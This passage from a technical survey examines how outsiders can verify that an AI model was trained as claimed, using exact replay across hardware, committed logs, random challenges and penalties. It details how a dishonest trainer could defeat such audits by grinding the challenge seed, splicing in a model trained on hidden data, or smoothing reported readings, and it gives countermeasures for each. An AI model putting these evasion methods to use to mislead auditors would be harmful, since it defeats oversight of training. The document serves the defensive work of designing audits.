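Xia and colleagues also require the verifier to use the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer. For a small fine-tuning job, a client can probably rent the GPUs. For a large run, the verifier doesn't necessarily need as many GPUs as the trainer. If the software allows it, the verifier can compute the gradients for each share of a batch one after another and add them in the order the cluster used. Training Open-1B took 28 seconds per step on 48 GPUs, so one such GPU would need at least 22 minutes per step, or about 37 hours for a segment of 100 steps.

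The largest models don't fit on one GPU. At 12 bytes per parameter, the training state of a model with 276 billion parameters takes up 3.3 TB and needs at least 42 GPUs with 80 GB each. If the developer uses chips that few others own, the only suitable machines may be in its own cluster.

If the replay runs on the developer's own machines, they could return the correct hash without doing any training, because the developer already has the logged checkpoint. The verifier would have to control the machines during the replay, including all the software on them. Even then, it would be relying on the developer's hardware.

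## Making replay exact across different hardware

A verifier that could reproduce the trainer's results bit for bit on its own machines would not have to rely on the trainer's hardware. Researchers have tried three ways to do this. The trainer can record how it rounded its numbers, so that the verifier can round them the same way. Both sides can use arithmetic that gives the same result on every device. Or the verifier can emulate the trainer's GPU in software.

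### Rounding logs

Differences between GPUs first appear in a number's last digits. Srivastava and colleagues therefore have the trainer and the verifier both compute in 64 bits and round every layer's output, including the gradients, to 32 bits. Rounding usually removes the difference, but not when the two results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, the sum of 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 is almost exactly halfway between two neighbouring 16-bit numbers. A computer that adds in 32 bits and then rounds to 16 gets either 23.375 or 23.390625, depending on the order of addition.

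The trainer therefore logs whether it rounded each number up or down, and the verifier copies that choice. Copying it every time would cause new errors, though. Suppose that both sides round to whole numbers and that their GPUs never differ by more than 0.001:

| Trainer's result | Verifier's result | Log entry | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4998, rounds down to 7 | 7.5003, rounds up to 8 | Down | Changes 8 to 7 |
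| 7.3001, rounds down to 7 | 7.3004, rounds down to 7 | Down | Keeps 7 |
| 7.0002, rounds down to 7 | 6.9997, rounds up to 7 | Ignore | Keeps 7 |

In the last row both sides get 7, but they reach it from opposite directions. If the trainer had logged "down", the verifier would have wrongly changed its 7 to a 6. So the trainer logs a direction only when its result is further than some threshold $\tau$ from the number it rounds to. If $\varepsilon$ is the spacing between rounded numbers and $d$ is the largest difference between the GPUs, a safe threshold satisfies

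$$d < \tau < \frac{\varepsilon}{2} - d$$

The lower limit prevents the false correction in the last row. The upper limit makes sure the trainer logs a direction whenever the two results could fall on opposite sides of a boundary. In the example, any threshold between 0.001 and 0.499 works.

A threshold of $\varepsilon/4$, the lowest that Srivastava and colleagues use, leaves the most room for differences between GPUs. A higher threshold produces more "ignore" entries, which makes the log easier to compress, so they searched for the highest threshold that worked for each type of layer. They found $0.305\varepsilon$ for a convolution and $0.499\varepsilon$ for normalization layers. The second figure leaves almost no margin. It comes from a sample of inputs, and an unusual input could produce a larger difference and make an honest trainer fail. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025)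 makes a similar objection to the whole method, that nothing guarantees the differences will stay within the extra digits.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method by training ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuning GPT-2 (117 million parameters) for one epoch on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. They used three NVIDIA GPUs: an A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti. Every pairing of trainer and verifier GPUs gave identical weights throughout the run. When the verifier rounded without using the log, its weights diverged from the trainer's.

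| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or writing to disk | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Verifier's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Size of the compressed log | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Numbers the verifier had to correct | About 25 | About 21 |

The trainer's steps took 17 to 38 percent longer, and the verifier's took 29 to 69 percent longer. The real slowdown is probably greater. A time of 24 seconds is very slow for a batch of 64 small images, which suggests that the baseline already used 64-bit arithmetic, and many GPUs are much slower in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit.

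Storage is the bigger obstacle. Each log entry has three possible values, so five entries fit into one byte, but every number in every layer's output needs an entry. For ResNet-50, the log of one step is about as large as a 32-bit copy of the model's weights. The log also grows with the batch. The GPT-2 steps processed only 512 tokens each and produced about 40 KB of log per token. At that rate, one of Open-1B's 4.7-million-token steps would need over 180 GB, and the whole run about 16,000 TB. A larger model would need more per token.

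Nearly all of this is wasted, since the verifier used about 25 of the roughly 456 million entries for a ResNet-50 step. Nobody yet knows how to predict which entries the verifier will use. Coarser rounding may help. When Srivastava and colleagues also cleared the last five bits of every 32-bit number, the verifier had nothing to correct in either task, though training took longer.

The log also gives a dishonest trainer some influence over the verifier's result. A trainer who knows the verifier's GPU could look for results near a rounding boundary and choose which way they round. Srivastava and colleagues argue that such choices are too few and too small to plant a particular backdoor. In their tests, models trained on different GPUs ended up 1.1 apart in $\ell_2$ distance, compared with 133 for models trained on the same data in a different order.

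But this argument holds only if the verifier follows the log just near a rounding boundary, and the published procedure doesn't check whether a result is near one. If the verifier's result is 6.8, which rounds up to 7, a false "down" entry would make it 6 instead. A false log could therefore shift almost any number by one unit in the last place. The verifier can prevent this by ignoring the log unless its own result is within $d$ of a boundary.

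The method also needs both sides to use the same random numbers. PyTorch's generator produced identical numbers on five types of GPU only when it generated at most 40,960 at a time, so Srivastava and colleagues drew longer sequences in blocks of that size. They did not extend the method to training on several GPUs.

### The same arithmetic on every device

RepOps, a software library from Gensyn, removes the need to log rounding choices by making every device carry out the same operations in the same order, so they all round the same way. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the output is a sum of products. RepOps lets a GPU compute many entries at once, but it adds the products within each entry one after another in a fixed order.

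Devices can also round individual operations differently, so fixing the order of operations is not enough. Many processors can compute $a \times b + c$ either as a single "fused" operation, rounding once at the end, or as two operations, rounding after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.61. The exact product is 5.6088, so the fused operation gives −0.0012. If the computer rounds the product first, it gets 5.61 − 5.61, which is 0. The compiler normally chooses between the two methods, and its choice depends on the device, so RepOps never uses the fused operation.

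Devices also differ in how they handle subnormals, which are numbers too close to zero for the usual format to hold at full precision (below about $10^{-38}$ in magnitude for 32-bit numbers). Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default. RepOps sets them to zero on every device, since all devices have to match the least capable one.

Even taking an average can cause a mismatch. To average six numbers, a CPU divides their sum by six, but an NVIDIA GPU multiplies it by a rounded value of one sixth, so the last digit may differ. RepOps-based training avoids this by always multiplying. It also uses the position-based random-number generator described earlier.

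The first version of RepOps handled only 32-bit numbers on a single GPU. Arun and colleagues found that training a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 67 percent longer than with ordinary PyTorch on an A100, and 374 percent longer on the smaller and older T4. Training DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter language model, took about three to four times as long as with PyTorch. Small models slow down more because they give the GPU less work to do in parallel.

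Modern training is much faster than these baselines because it uses 16-bit numbers and tensor cores, the NVIDIA GPU units specialised for matrix multiplication. The chip fixes how tensor cores add floating-point numbers, and the method differs between generations, so a library that has to give the same answer on a laptop can't simply use them.

Using whole numbers avoids this problem because adding them involves no rounding, so the order doesn't matter as long as the total fits in the available bits. Open-1B converts the inputs to most of its matrix multiplications into 8-bit whole numbers, and the tensor cores add up the products as 32-bit whole numbers. On a machine with eight GPUs, this method was about 1.8 times faster than the 16-bit version of RepOps.

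### Replaying a cluster's step on one machine

Gensyn trained Open-1B, which has 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens using six machines with eight H100 GPUs each. For most of the run, every GPU processed six microbatches per step and added up the gradients. The eight GPUs in each machine then combined their gradients, and the six machines combined the results.

In NVIDIA's standard communication library, the order of these additions depends on the cluster, so Donaghy and colleagues replaced the library with operations that add in a fixed order. Within a machine, each GPU adds up one part of the gradient. The others send it their versions of that part, and it adds them in order of GPU number. The machines then combine their results in pairs.

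A single computer can repeat the whole step by acting as each of the 48 GPUs in turn:

1. Load the full training state at the start of the step.
2. Process GPU 0's six microbatches one at a time, and average their gradients.
3. Do the same for GPUs 1 to 7, adding each result to a running total in that order. Dividing by eight gives the average for machine 0.
4. Repeat this for machines 1 to 5.
5. Combine the six averages in the same pairs as the cluster did, and divide by six.
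6. Apply the optimizer, hash the new state, and compare the result with the logged hash.

If $M_0$ to $M_5$ are the averages from the six machines, the fifth step computes

$$\frac{\big((M_0 + M_1) + (M_2 + M_3)\big) + (M_4 + M_5)}{6}$$

with the additions grouped exactly as the brackets show. The computer can add $M_0$ and $M_1$ as soon as it has both, so it never has to store all six. It can also move partial sums to disk until it needs them.

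The weights and optimizer moments take about 16 GB, and the gradients need more memory. The audit software runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple's chips, and ordinary x86 and ARM processors. Donaghy and colleagues don't report how long a replay takes on any of them, but their throughput figures imply about $5 \times 10^{16}$ operations per step. A laptop that performed a trillion operations per second would need around 15 hours to replay one step.

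### Steps between checkpoints

Open-1B has a hash for every step but a checkpoint only for every hundredth. Donaghy and colleagues say that anyone can verify any step, but they don't explain where the starting state for a step between checkpoints comes from. With the published material, a verifier could, for example, check step 12,350 by loading the checkpoint from step 12,300 and replaying 50 steps, comparing the hash after each one. Checking a single step this way means replaying about 50 steps on average.

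Having different people check scattered single steps would therefore waste computation. If one person replays the whole segment, each step they compute also checks a step of the log. Or somebody who has already replayed the first 49 steps could pass on the resulting state. The recipient wouldn't have to trust the sender, because they could check the state against the published hash.

Open-1B shows that a trainer can carry out a run of this size under these restrictions. There is less evidence that replay works on other hardware. The steps that the cluster repeated matched, but Donaghy and colleagues do not report how many steps anyone has replayed on a different kind of machine.

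### The price of Open-1B

The run took 29.5 days, including interruptions. To measure the cost of reproducibility, Donaghy and colleagues trained the same architecture with ordinary PyTorch in 16 bits and compared the speeds, leaving out the time for hashing:

| Machines | PyTorch, 16-bit (tokens per second) | RepOps, 16-bit | RepOps, 8-bit (as in Open-1B) | PyTorch's advantage over 8-bit RepOps |
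|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 | 6.8 times |
| 2 | 534,000 | 46,800 | 82,700 | 6.5 times |
| 4 | 923,000 | 91,800 | 159,700 | 5.8 times |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 | 5.2 times |

At PyTorch's speed, six machines could have processed the 400 billion tokens in about four days. With RepOps, the GPUs reached about 5 percent of their rated computing power, compared with 27 percent for PyTorch on the same six machines and 41 percent for PyTorch on one machine.

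The gap narrowed largely because the cluster had a slow network, which slowed PyTorch more than RepOps because PyTorch had less computation to do between exchanges. The narrowing is therefore weak evidence about RepOps itself. On a faster network, the gap at six machines might stay closer to the 6.8 measured on one.

RepOps also slows communication between machines. Combining an 804 MB block of gradients took 13 percent longer than with NVIDIA's library on two machines and three and a half times as long on six. RepOps combines gradients in pairs, which works best when the number of machines is a power of two, so the slowdown might have been smaller on eight.

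Hashing the training state added another 6 seconds to every step, or 21 percent of the total time on six machines. With hashing included, Open-1B's actual setup was 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. The hashing delay is probably avoidable, because the software copied the state from the GPUs to ordinary memory before hashing it, and Gensyn plans to hash on the GPUs instead.

The model was also worse. After 400 billion tokens, its training loss was about 0.2 nats higher than that of the 16-bit PyTorch version (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural), so it gave the correct next token about 18 percent less probability on average. For comparison, the loss of Open-1B on held-out text fell by 0.2 nats over most of the run, from 50 billion to 400 billion tokens.

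The likely cause is the 8-bit arithmetic rather than the fixed order of operations. A trainer could avoid it by using RepOps in 16 bits, but training would take about 1.7 times as long again on six machines. The 8-bit format also made training less stable. In early versions of the model, gradients grew steadily, and Donaghy and colleagues had to change the attention code and the way the software converts weights to 8 bits.

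### Whether outsiders can inspect RepOps

Donaghy and colleagues call RepOps proprietary, although they have released the training code and the audit software. Arun and colleagues mention a public demonstration that reproduces certain Llama models on CPUs and GPUs, and Gensyn's page about its verification system, *Verde*, links to that demonstration. Outsiders can therefore run RepOps, but the demonstration and the audit software don't show whether they can read and modify the library's full source code.

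A verifier who runs Gensyn's library is using Gensyn's software to check Gensyn's model. The library could in principle be written to detect a published step and return the expected hash. Without the source code, the verifier can still check that changing one training example changes the hash, and that the gradient is close to the one ordinary PyTorch computes from the same weights and data, though the last digits will differ. The best check would be a second library, written by somebody else from a precise description of the order of operations. If it produced the same hashes, the verifier would no longer have to trust Gensyn's code.

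### Imitating the trainer's GPU

Both rounding logs and RepOps require the trainer to prepare before the run starts. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) shift the work to the verifier instead. They worked out how NVIDIA's tensor cores do arithmetic and wrote a program that reproduces it exactly on an ordinary CPU.

A tensor core multiplies small blocks of numbers, called tiles. For tiles of 16 by 16, each entry of the result is a starting value plus 16 products. NVIDIA doesn't fully document how the chip adds these 17 numbers, so Badash and colleagues found out by experiment. They set some of the numbers to about plus or minus a million, so that these would cancel out, and set the rest to about a millionth. A small number is lost if the chip adds it together with the large ones, but stays in the result if the chip adds the large ones separately. They worked out the order of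 addition by testing every possible group this way.

Ampere GPUs, such as the A100, add the starting value and the first eight products, then add the remaining eight products to the result. Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, add the starting value and all 16 products at once.

Further tests added the products 1, −1 and a very small number. The correct total is the small number, but it disappears if it is below a certain size, and that size shows how many digits the chip keeps. Ampere keeps 24 binary digits and Hopper 25. In both generations, the chip lines up the numbers with the largest one and cuts off the digits that don't fit, whereas the usual standard rounds to the nearest value. A normal CPU program would therefore give a different answer even if it added the numbers in the right order.

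The program covers three NVIDIA generations (Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace) and three number formats (16-bit FP16 and BF16, and 8-bit FP8). It matched the hardware exactly in 100,000 multiplications of random tiles. Badash and colleagues found the same structure in Lovelace as in Ampere, but their paper opens with a sum that gives 0 on a Lovelace GPU and 0.0020 on an Ampere one. By their own description of Ampere, both GPUs should give 0.

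Other groups have modelled more chips. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers ten GPU architectures, eight from NVIDIA and two from AMD. The University of Leeds' *New preprint accurate models of NVIDIA tensor cores* describes models ranging from the V100 to the recent B200.

The Hawkeye program took between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor. Badash and colleagues consider this acceptable because a verifier needs to repeat a computation only once. That is reasonable for a single multiplication, but a training step with as much arithmetic as one of Open-1B's would take about seven months at this speed. A version that runs on GPUs could be much faster, but nobody has reported one. For now, the program is better suited to a dispute that the two sides have already narrowed to one matrix multiplication.

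Replaying a full training step would also require several things that Hawkeye doesn't yet provide. Large matrices consist of many tiles, and the verifier has to know the order in which the trainer's software combined them. Badash and colleagues leave attention, convolutions, integration into a complete model and support for several GPUs to future work. Other software already reproduces NVIDIA's versions of simpler functions, such as exponentials.

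They also state that the verifier needs to know only which GPU the trainer used. That is enough for a single tile, but for a whole step the verifier also needs to know the exact kernels. If some of those kernels use atomic additions, the order of the additions depends on timing, and no simulation can recover it. A trainer would therefore still have to use deterministic kernels, with the drawbacks described in the previous section, but could keep its tensor cores and usual number formats.

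None of the three methods yet offers exact replay across different hardware at a price that a leading developer would be likely to accept. RepOps is the only one that anyone has used for a large training run, and it is also the most expensive for the trainer:

| | Rounding logs | RepOps | Hawkeye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the trainer | Steps 17 to 38 percent longer, plus 20 to 96 MB of log per step | Training 5.2 to 6.8 times slower, plus 6 seconds of hashing per step | None for matrix multiplication, but other kernels must be deterministic |
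| Cost to the verifier | Steps 29 to 69 percent longer | The same slow arithmetic, with one machine doing the work of the whole cluster | 41 to 53 seconds for one large matrix multiplication |
| Verifier's hardware | A different NVIDIA GPU (three types tested) | NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips, x86 and ARM processors | An ordinary CPU |
| Largest demonstration | Training a 23-million-parameter model and fine-tuning a 117-million-parameter one, each on one GPU | Training a 1.61-billion-parameter model on 48 GPUs | Single matrix multiplications |

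## Committing to the log and choosing what to replay

A verifier who replays some of the segments learns something about the rest only if the trainer could not know, while writing the log, which ones the verifier would pick.

### The order of an audit

Xia and colleagues divide an audit into five phases:

1. Before training, the client and the trainer fix the specification, which covers the base model and all the settings. The client publishes a Merkle root of the dataset. They also fix the rule for choosing what to replay and the size of the sample.
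2. During training, the trainer hashes a record of every step. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so the records form a chain. The trainer also saves regular checkpoints.
3. After the last step, the trainer seals the log by publishing the last hash in the chain, a Merkle root of all the records, and a hash of the final weights. The verifier acknowledges the seal and notes the time.
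4. The verifier waits for a random number that did not exist when the trainer sealed the log, and uses it to draw the steps to replay. This draw is the challenge.
5. The trainer hands over the checkpoints, batches and records for those steps, and the verifier replays them.

A trainer could exploit almost any change to this order. If it published the dataset's root only after training, it could first add examples to support its false checkpoints, such as the altered images in the earlier forgeries. If it declared the settings after training, it could choose the tiny learning rate that made invented checkpoints pass.

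If the trainer publishes nothing until the end, it can start from the final weights and invent a history that leads to them. The chain doesn't prevent this, because it fixes the order of the records but not when the trainer wrote them. The trainer therefore has to send out hashes during the run, as in *SciCheck*.

The worst mistake would be to choose which segments to replay before the trainer has committed to the log. A trainer who knew which 28 of 810 segments the verifier would replay could train those 28 honestly and make up the rest, using only 3.5 percent of the full run's computation.

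Even a partial leak of which segments will be checked is harmful. *SciCheck* spreads its draws over the epochs, but their total number is fixed, so after seeing the last one, the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. The proposed remedy is to give every segment the same independent chance of selection. The number of replays then varies from run to run, but the trainer can learn nothing about later draws from earlier ones.

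In the last phase, Xia and colleagues treat a missing record as a failure, because otherwise a trainer could hide cheating by claiming to have lost the checkpoint that would reveal it.

### Where the random number comes from

The two sides could avoid waiting for a random number by computing the challenge from the sealed log itself, for instance by using its Merkle root as the seed, but the trainer could then try different logs. Suppose 81 of the 810 segments are false and the verifier replays 28. A random draw misses all the false ones about 5 percent of the time. The trainer can change an irrelevant detail in one record, recompute the root, see which segments it would select, and repeat until the draw misses every false segment. This would take about 20 attempts, each taking a handful of hashes.

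A random beacon prevents this. It is a public service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals. Xia and colleagues use drand, in which several independent parties produce each number jointly, so predicting it would require enough of them to collude. The verifier takes the first number published after the seal and hashes it together with the last hash in the trainer's chain. *OVIG* does much the same, but also allows the hash of a later blockchain block in place of the beacon.

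The beacon helps only if the trainer gets a single attempt. A trainer who could submit several seals, or pick among several beacon rounds after seeing them, could again wait for a favourable draw. The verifier must therefore accept only one seal per run, use the beacon round the rule specifies, and count a run as failed if the trainer withdraws after the draw.

The verifier could also generate the random number itself. This is enough for a client checking its own contractor, but an outsider would have to trust that the verifier drew the number after the log was sealed and didn't share it with the trainer. With a beacon, anyone can recompute the draw. The main prototype by Xia and colleagues used random numbers generated locally after sealing. They tried a real beacon only in a separate test with a toy model, where the draw picked steps 6, 7 and 13 out of 20 and happened to include the one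 fabricated step, 7.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) repeats the cycle of commitment and challenge at every training step. A program called an attestor runs alongside the training and records hashes of the state before and after each step. It then randomly decides whether to replay that step immediately, which it does for about 1 percent of steps. The trainer doesn't have to store checkpoints for a later audit. The system slowed training of a two-billion-parameter model by at most 19 percent.

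However, the attestor runs on the trainer's machine. The fast version relies on disguising the program's code so that the trainer can't copy or alter it, which Liu and Sharma present as an engineering assumption. This is a much weaker basis for security than a hash function, especially against a developer with skilled engineers and full control of the hardware.

They also require the trainer to register each attempt, and they treat an abandoned run as a failure. This rule is essential because a trainer who cheats only a little could otherwise retry until the check misses every altered step. Under a 1 percent check, a trainer who alters 100 steps escapes detection with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37 percent, and would need fewer than three runs on average. Their claim that retrying is impractical because it would take about 100 full runs is therefore wrong for small amounts of cheating.

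### How many segments to replay

Suppose a log has $N$ segments, of which $k$ are bad, and the verifier replays $s$ of them, chosen at random. There are $\binom{N}{s}$ possible samples, and $\binom{N-k}{s}$ of them contain only good segments. The chance of drawing at least one bad segment is therefore

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}$$

If replay is exact, this is also the chance of detecting the cheat. Allowing a tolerance lowers that chance, because a bad segment may pass even when the verifier replays it.

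With one bad segment the formula reduces to $s/N$, so the chance of detection equals the share of the run that the verifier replays. Open-1B's log has 810 segments. The table shows how many of them a verifier would have to replay for a 95 percent chance of detection. The times assume that replay runs at the training speeds that Donaghy and colleagues report for the main part of the run, with hashing:

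| Bad segments | Replays needed | Share of the run | Time on the original 48 GPUs | Time on one machine with 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 770 | 95% | 25 days | 105 days |
| 8 | 252 | 31% | 8 days | 34 days |
| 81 | 28 | 3.5% | 22 hours | 4 days |

Sampling therefore catches widespread cheating with few replays, but it rarely catches a single altered segment. Replaying 28 segments almost always exposes a trainer who faked a tenth of the run, but it would find a single bad segment only 3.5 percent of the time. If there were eight bad segments, it would find at least one of them 25 percent of the time.

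The number of replays needed depends much less on the length of the run than on the share of its segments that are bad. If a tenth of the segments are bad, 29 replays are enough for a run of any length. But if only one segment is bad, a run ten times as long needs ten times as many replays.

*SciCheck* tests the formula experimentally. Its trainers stopped early and faked the rest of the run, and the verifier replayed ten segments. The formula predicts that at most 35 percent of logs should pass when a tenth of the run is fake, 3 percent when three tenths are, and 0.1 percent when half is. The observed rates for three small models were 31 to 49 percent, 2 to 4 percent, and zero. The 49 percent rate was mostly due to chance in which segments the verifier drew.

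Shorter segments improve detection when the false steps are consecutive. Suppose a trainer fakes the last tenth of a run and the verifier can replay 300 steps. The verifier catches the trainer about 27 percent of the time by replaying three segments of 100 steps, and about 96 percent of the time by replaying 30 segments of 10 steps. If only one step is altered, segment length makes no difference, because the chance of detection equals the share of steps replayed.

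One altered step also makes only one segment bad, even though it changes every later checkpoint. The steps after it start from the altered weights and follow the declared procedure, so a replay of any later segment passes.

### A false history with one jump

A trainer could exploit this to present a log almost unrelated to the released model. Suppose it trained its real model partly on data it wants to hide. It then trains a second model honestly on the declared data and logs that run. In the last segment of the log, it replaces the second model's final checkpoint with the real model. The other 809 of the 810 segments are genuine, so replaying 28 segments chosen at random would expose the fraud 3.5 percent of the time.

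This doubles the developer's computation, so a contractor trying to save money would have no reason to do it. But a developer with something to hide from a regulator might well do it anyway.

Three checks that need little compute make the trick harder. The verifier should first confirm that the log is one continuous run, with each segment starting from the exact state in which the previous one ended and the last state matching the released model. Comparing hashes is enough. *SciCheck* doesn't yet include this check, so a trainer could submit the segments of one run with the model from another, without needing a jump. *OVIG* stores the checkpoints as a single sequence, anchored at its ends to the declared starting model and the returned model. Liu and Sharma do something similar at every step, using compact fingerprints of the weights.

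The verifier should also always replay the last segment. The developer could still evade this check by moving the jump to the middle of the log if it used the hidden data only in the first half of the real run. The genuine second half would then follow the jump and pass every replay.

The last check is to measure how far the weights move in every segment. For Open-1B, the verifier would have to read all 810 checkpoints, about 13 TB, but would not have to train anything. Two separately trained models are usually far apart, so a jump between them should stand out. In the closest experiment, Jia and colleagues tested a splice on a small image classifier, and the jump was much longer than any honest step.

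The verifier has to measure the distance between checkpoints, not just compare the lengths of their weight vectors. Donaghy and colleagues logged these lengths for Open-1B every 100 steps, but two models trained with the same recipe will have weight vectors of about the same length, so comparing lengths would not reveal a jump from one model to the other. For example, two weight vectors of length 50 at right angles are 71 apart, even though their lengths are equal. The loss would probably not reveal the jump either, since both models are about equally good.

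A developer who expects this check can split the jump into smaller moves, but this creates more false segments for random replays to find. If the two models are a distance $D$ apart and no segment can move the weights further than $L$ without attracting attention, the false path needs at least $D/L$ segments. If $D$ is 70 and $L$ is 1, for example, the developer needs at least 70 false segments, and 28 random replays would find at least one of them 92 percent of the time.

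The limit must vary over the run, because honest segments move the weights further when the learning rate is high, and the developer will put the jump wherever the limit is loosest. The verifier should replay a random sample as well as the suspicious segments, since replaying only the largest updates allows the attack described earlier, in which a forger draws the checks to larger genuine updates. Measuring distances won't catch a segment that contains a few undeclared examples, which may be enough to plant a backdoor, because such a segment moves the weights about as far as an honest one.

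### Directing the sample towards unusual steps

Xia and colleagues use readings in the log to decide where to look. For each step $i$, they take the change in loss since the previous step, $d_i$, and the size of the weight update, $u_i$. They then compute a score for how unusual the step is:

$$a_i = \frac{|d_i - m(d)|}{b(d)} + \frac{|u_i - m(u)|}{b(u)}$$

Here $m$ is the median over all steps and $b$ measures the typical distance from the median. The 15 percent of steps with the highest scores form a priority group. The verifier draws 80 percent of its sample at random from this group and the rest at random from the remaining steps. It counts only failed replays against the trainer, not high scores.

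For a run of 200 steps and a sample of ten, the verifier draws eight steps from a priority group of 30 and two from the other 192. If five steps are bad and three of them are in the priority group, the chance of drawing a bad one is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{27}{8}}{\binom{30}{8}} \cdot \frac{\binom{187}{2}}{\binom{192}{2}} = 64\%$$

compared with 23 percent for a uniform sample. If none of the five is in the priority group, the chance falls to 5 percent, because only the last two draws can find them.

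Both cases occurred when Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, five of them altered. Multiplying the learning rate by four put three of the five altered steps in the priority group in all three runs. Skipping the weight update put one altered step there in one run and none in the other two. The skipped updates probably did not stand out because the learning rate fell towards zero during the run, which made small updates normal.

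These percentages count only the cases where the sample includes a skipped update itself. To replay a sampled step, the verifier has to start from the checkpoint before it, so it also checks the steps in between. With a checkpoint every five steps, a uniform sample of ten covers at least one of the five skipped updates 55 percent of the time. The directed sample does so 15, 55 and 38 percent of the time in the three runs.

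To measure the effect on audit time, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 steps. For each type of cheating, they worked out how large a sample each method needs for a 90 percent chance of a direct hit. They then timed audits of those sizes on the same honest run:

| Cheating | Bad steps in the priority group | Uniform sample | Directed sample | Median audit time, uniform and directed | Change |
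|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate times four, 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | 265 s and 135 s | −49% |
| Learning rate times four, 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | 189 s and 63 s | −67% |
| Skipped update, 5 steps | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | 265 s and 365 s | +38% |

All 29 audits of the honest run passed, and all nine audits of altered runs ended in rejection. But Xia and colleagues set the sample sizes using their knowledge of which steps they had altered. A real verifier doesn't know how many steps are bad or how many of them look unusual, so it couldn't have known that 12 replays would be enough in the first case or that it would need 46 in the last.

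The run was also too short for sampling to save time. The program replays each selected step separately, often repeating steps it has already replayed, so auditing all 100 steps took 395 step replays and 766 seconds. At that speed, replaying all 100 steps once, in order, would have taken about 194 seconds, less than the 265 seconds for the uniform sample of 37. Sampling saves work on long runs, where the selected segments rarely overlap.

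The time each replay takes is easy to predict. On the 7-billion-parameter model, replaying took about 3.6 seconds per step, roughly the same as training, and loading a checkpoint took about 0.1 seconds. Those were small LoRA checkpoints already in memory, so a full checkpoint of a large model would take longer to load.

A more serious weakness is that the trainer reports the readings. A trainer who skips an update can report an ordinary loss and update size, and only a replay of that step would expose the lie. Xia and colleagues simulated this by smoothing the readings at the five altered steps. None of those steps then fell in the priority group, and the verifier needed a sample of 92 out of 200, compared with 74 for uniform sampling. Distances that the verifier measures between committed checkpoints are safer, because the trainer can't misreport them.

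A verifier who wants to use the readings should therefore first choose a uniform sample large enough for its purpose, then add directed checks. This gives up the savings in the table, but a trainer gains nothing by making its cheating look ordinary.

### Deposits and penalties

Checking part of a run may be enough if the trainer has a lot to lose. Suppose that a trainer gains $G$ from a cheat that goes undetected and loses $\Lambda$ if the verifier catches it. With a probability of detection $P$, cheating loses money on average when

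$$\frac{\Lambda}{G} > \frac{1-P}{P}$$

For the 810-segment run with 28 replays, a penalty of about a twentieth of the gain from cheating deters a trainer who falsifies 81 segments. The penalty has to be about three times the gain if the trainer falsifies eight segments, and 28 times the gain if the trainer falsifies one.

*OVIG* adds the risk that an honest trainer fails the audit by accident. The client puts the trainer's fee $R$ in escrow, and the trainer pays a deposit, from which it forfeits an amount $L$ if it fails. The forfeited amount must at least cover the verifiers' fee. Honest training is the better choice when

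$$(P - \eta)(R + L) > S + (1-P)V$$

where $\eta$ is the chance that an honest trainer fails, $S$ is the computing cost that the cheat saves, and $V$ is any other benefit to the trainer if the cheat succeeds.

For example, a job might have a fee of $120,000 and 500 segments, of which the verifiers replay 25. *OVIG* assumes that $\eta$ is 0.5 percent. A contractor who fakes 50 segments to save $10,000 has a 93 percent chance of being caught. The left side, the expected loss from cheating, is over $111,000 even without a forfeit, so the risk of losing the fee is enough to deter the contractor.

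Suppose somebody offers the contractor $1 million to plant a backdoor, which requires altering only one segment. The chance of detection is 5 percent, so the forfeit would have to exceed about $21 million to deter the contractor, and few contractors could deposit that much for a job of this size. If the run had 5,000 segments and the verifiers still replayed 25, the chance of detection would fall to 0.5 percent, the same as $\eta$, the chance of failing an honest trainer. No forfeit would then work, because it would fall on honest and dishonest trainers equally often. Exact replay helps by bringing $\eta$ close to zero.

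Penalties therefore suit contractors who might skip work to save computing costs. Cheating brings them a limited gain, a worthwhile saving requires many false segments, and the client can hold the fee and deposit until the audit is over. Repeat business adds to the deterrent. If a contractor alters one segment in each of 20 runs like Open-1B, and the client does 28 replays per run, the contractor has about a 50 percent chance of being caught at least once.

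Penalties work much less well against a developer that stands to gain far more than any deposit it could make, or that expects to go bankrupt before anyone can collect. They also work poorly against a government, which may value a hidden capability more than money and which nobody can force to pay. Both sets of calculations assume that the trainer weighs gains and losses rationally and that somebody can enforce the penalty. Xia and colleagues point out that their experiments produce evidence for rejecting a log but don't measure whether penalties deter anyone. If penalties don't deter the trainer, the verifier has to rely on detection alone, and to be 95 percent sure of finding one altered segment it has to replay 95 percent of the run.

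## Settling a mismatch between trainer and verifier

When a replay doesn't match the log, the trainer can blame the verifier's machine or software, and the verifier can blame the log. The judge who settles the dispute may have far less computing power than either of them, so the usual solution is to find the first step where their results differ and have the judge recompute only that step.

### The verification game

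Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, call this procedure the verification game. They designed it for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, which can reliably check only very small computations, and they credit the basic idea to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum. Srivastava and colleagues adapted it to training:

1. The trainer builds a Merkle tree over its checkpoints and gives the verifier the root, the settings and everything else needed to repeat the run.
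2. The verifier repeats the training, saves checkpoints at the same intervals, and builds its own tree.
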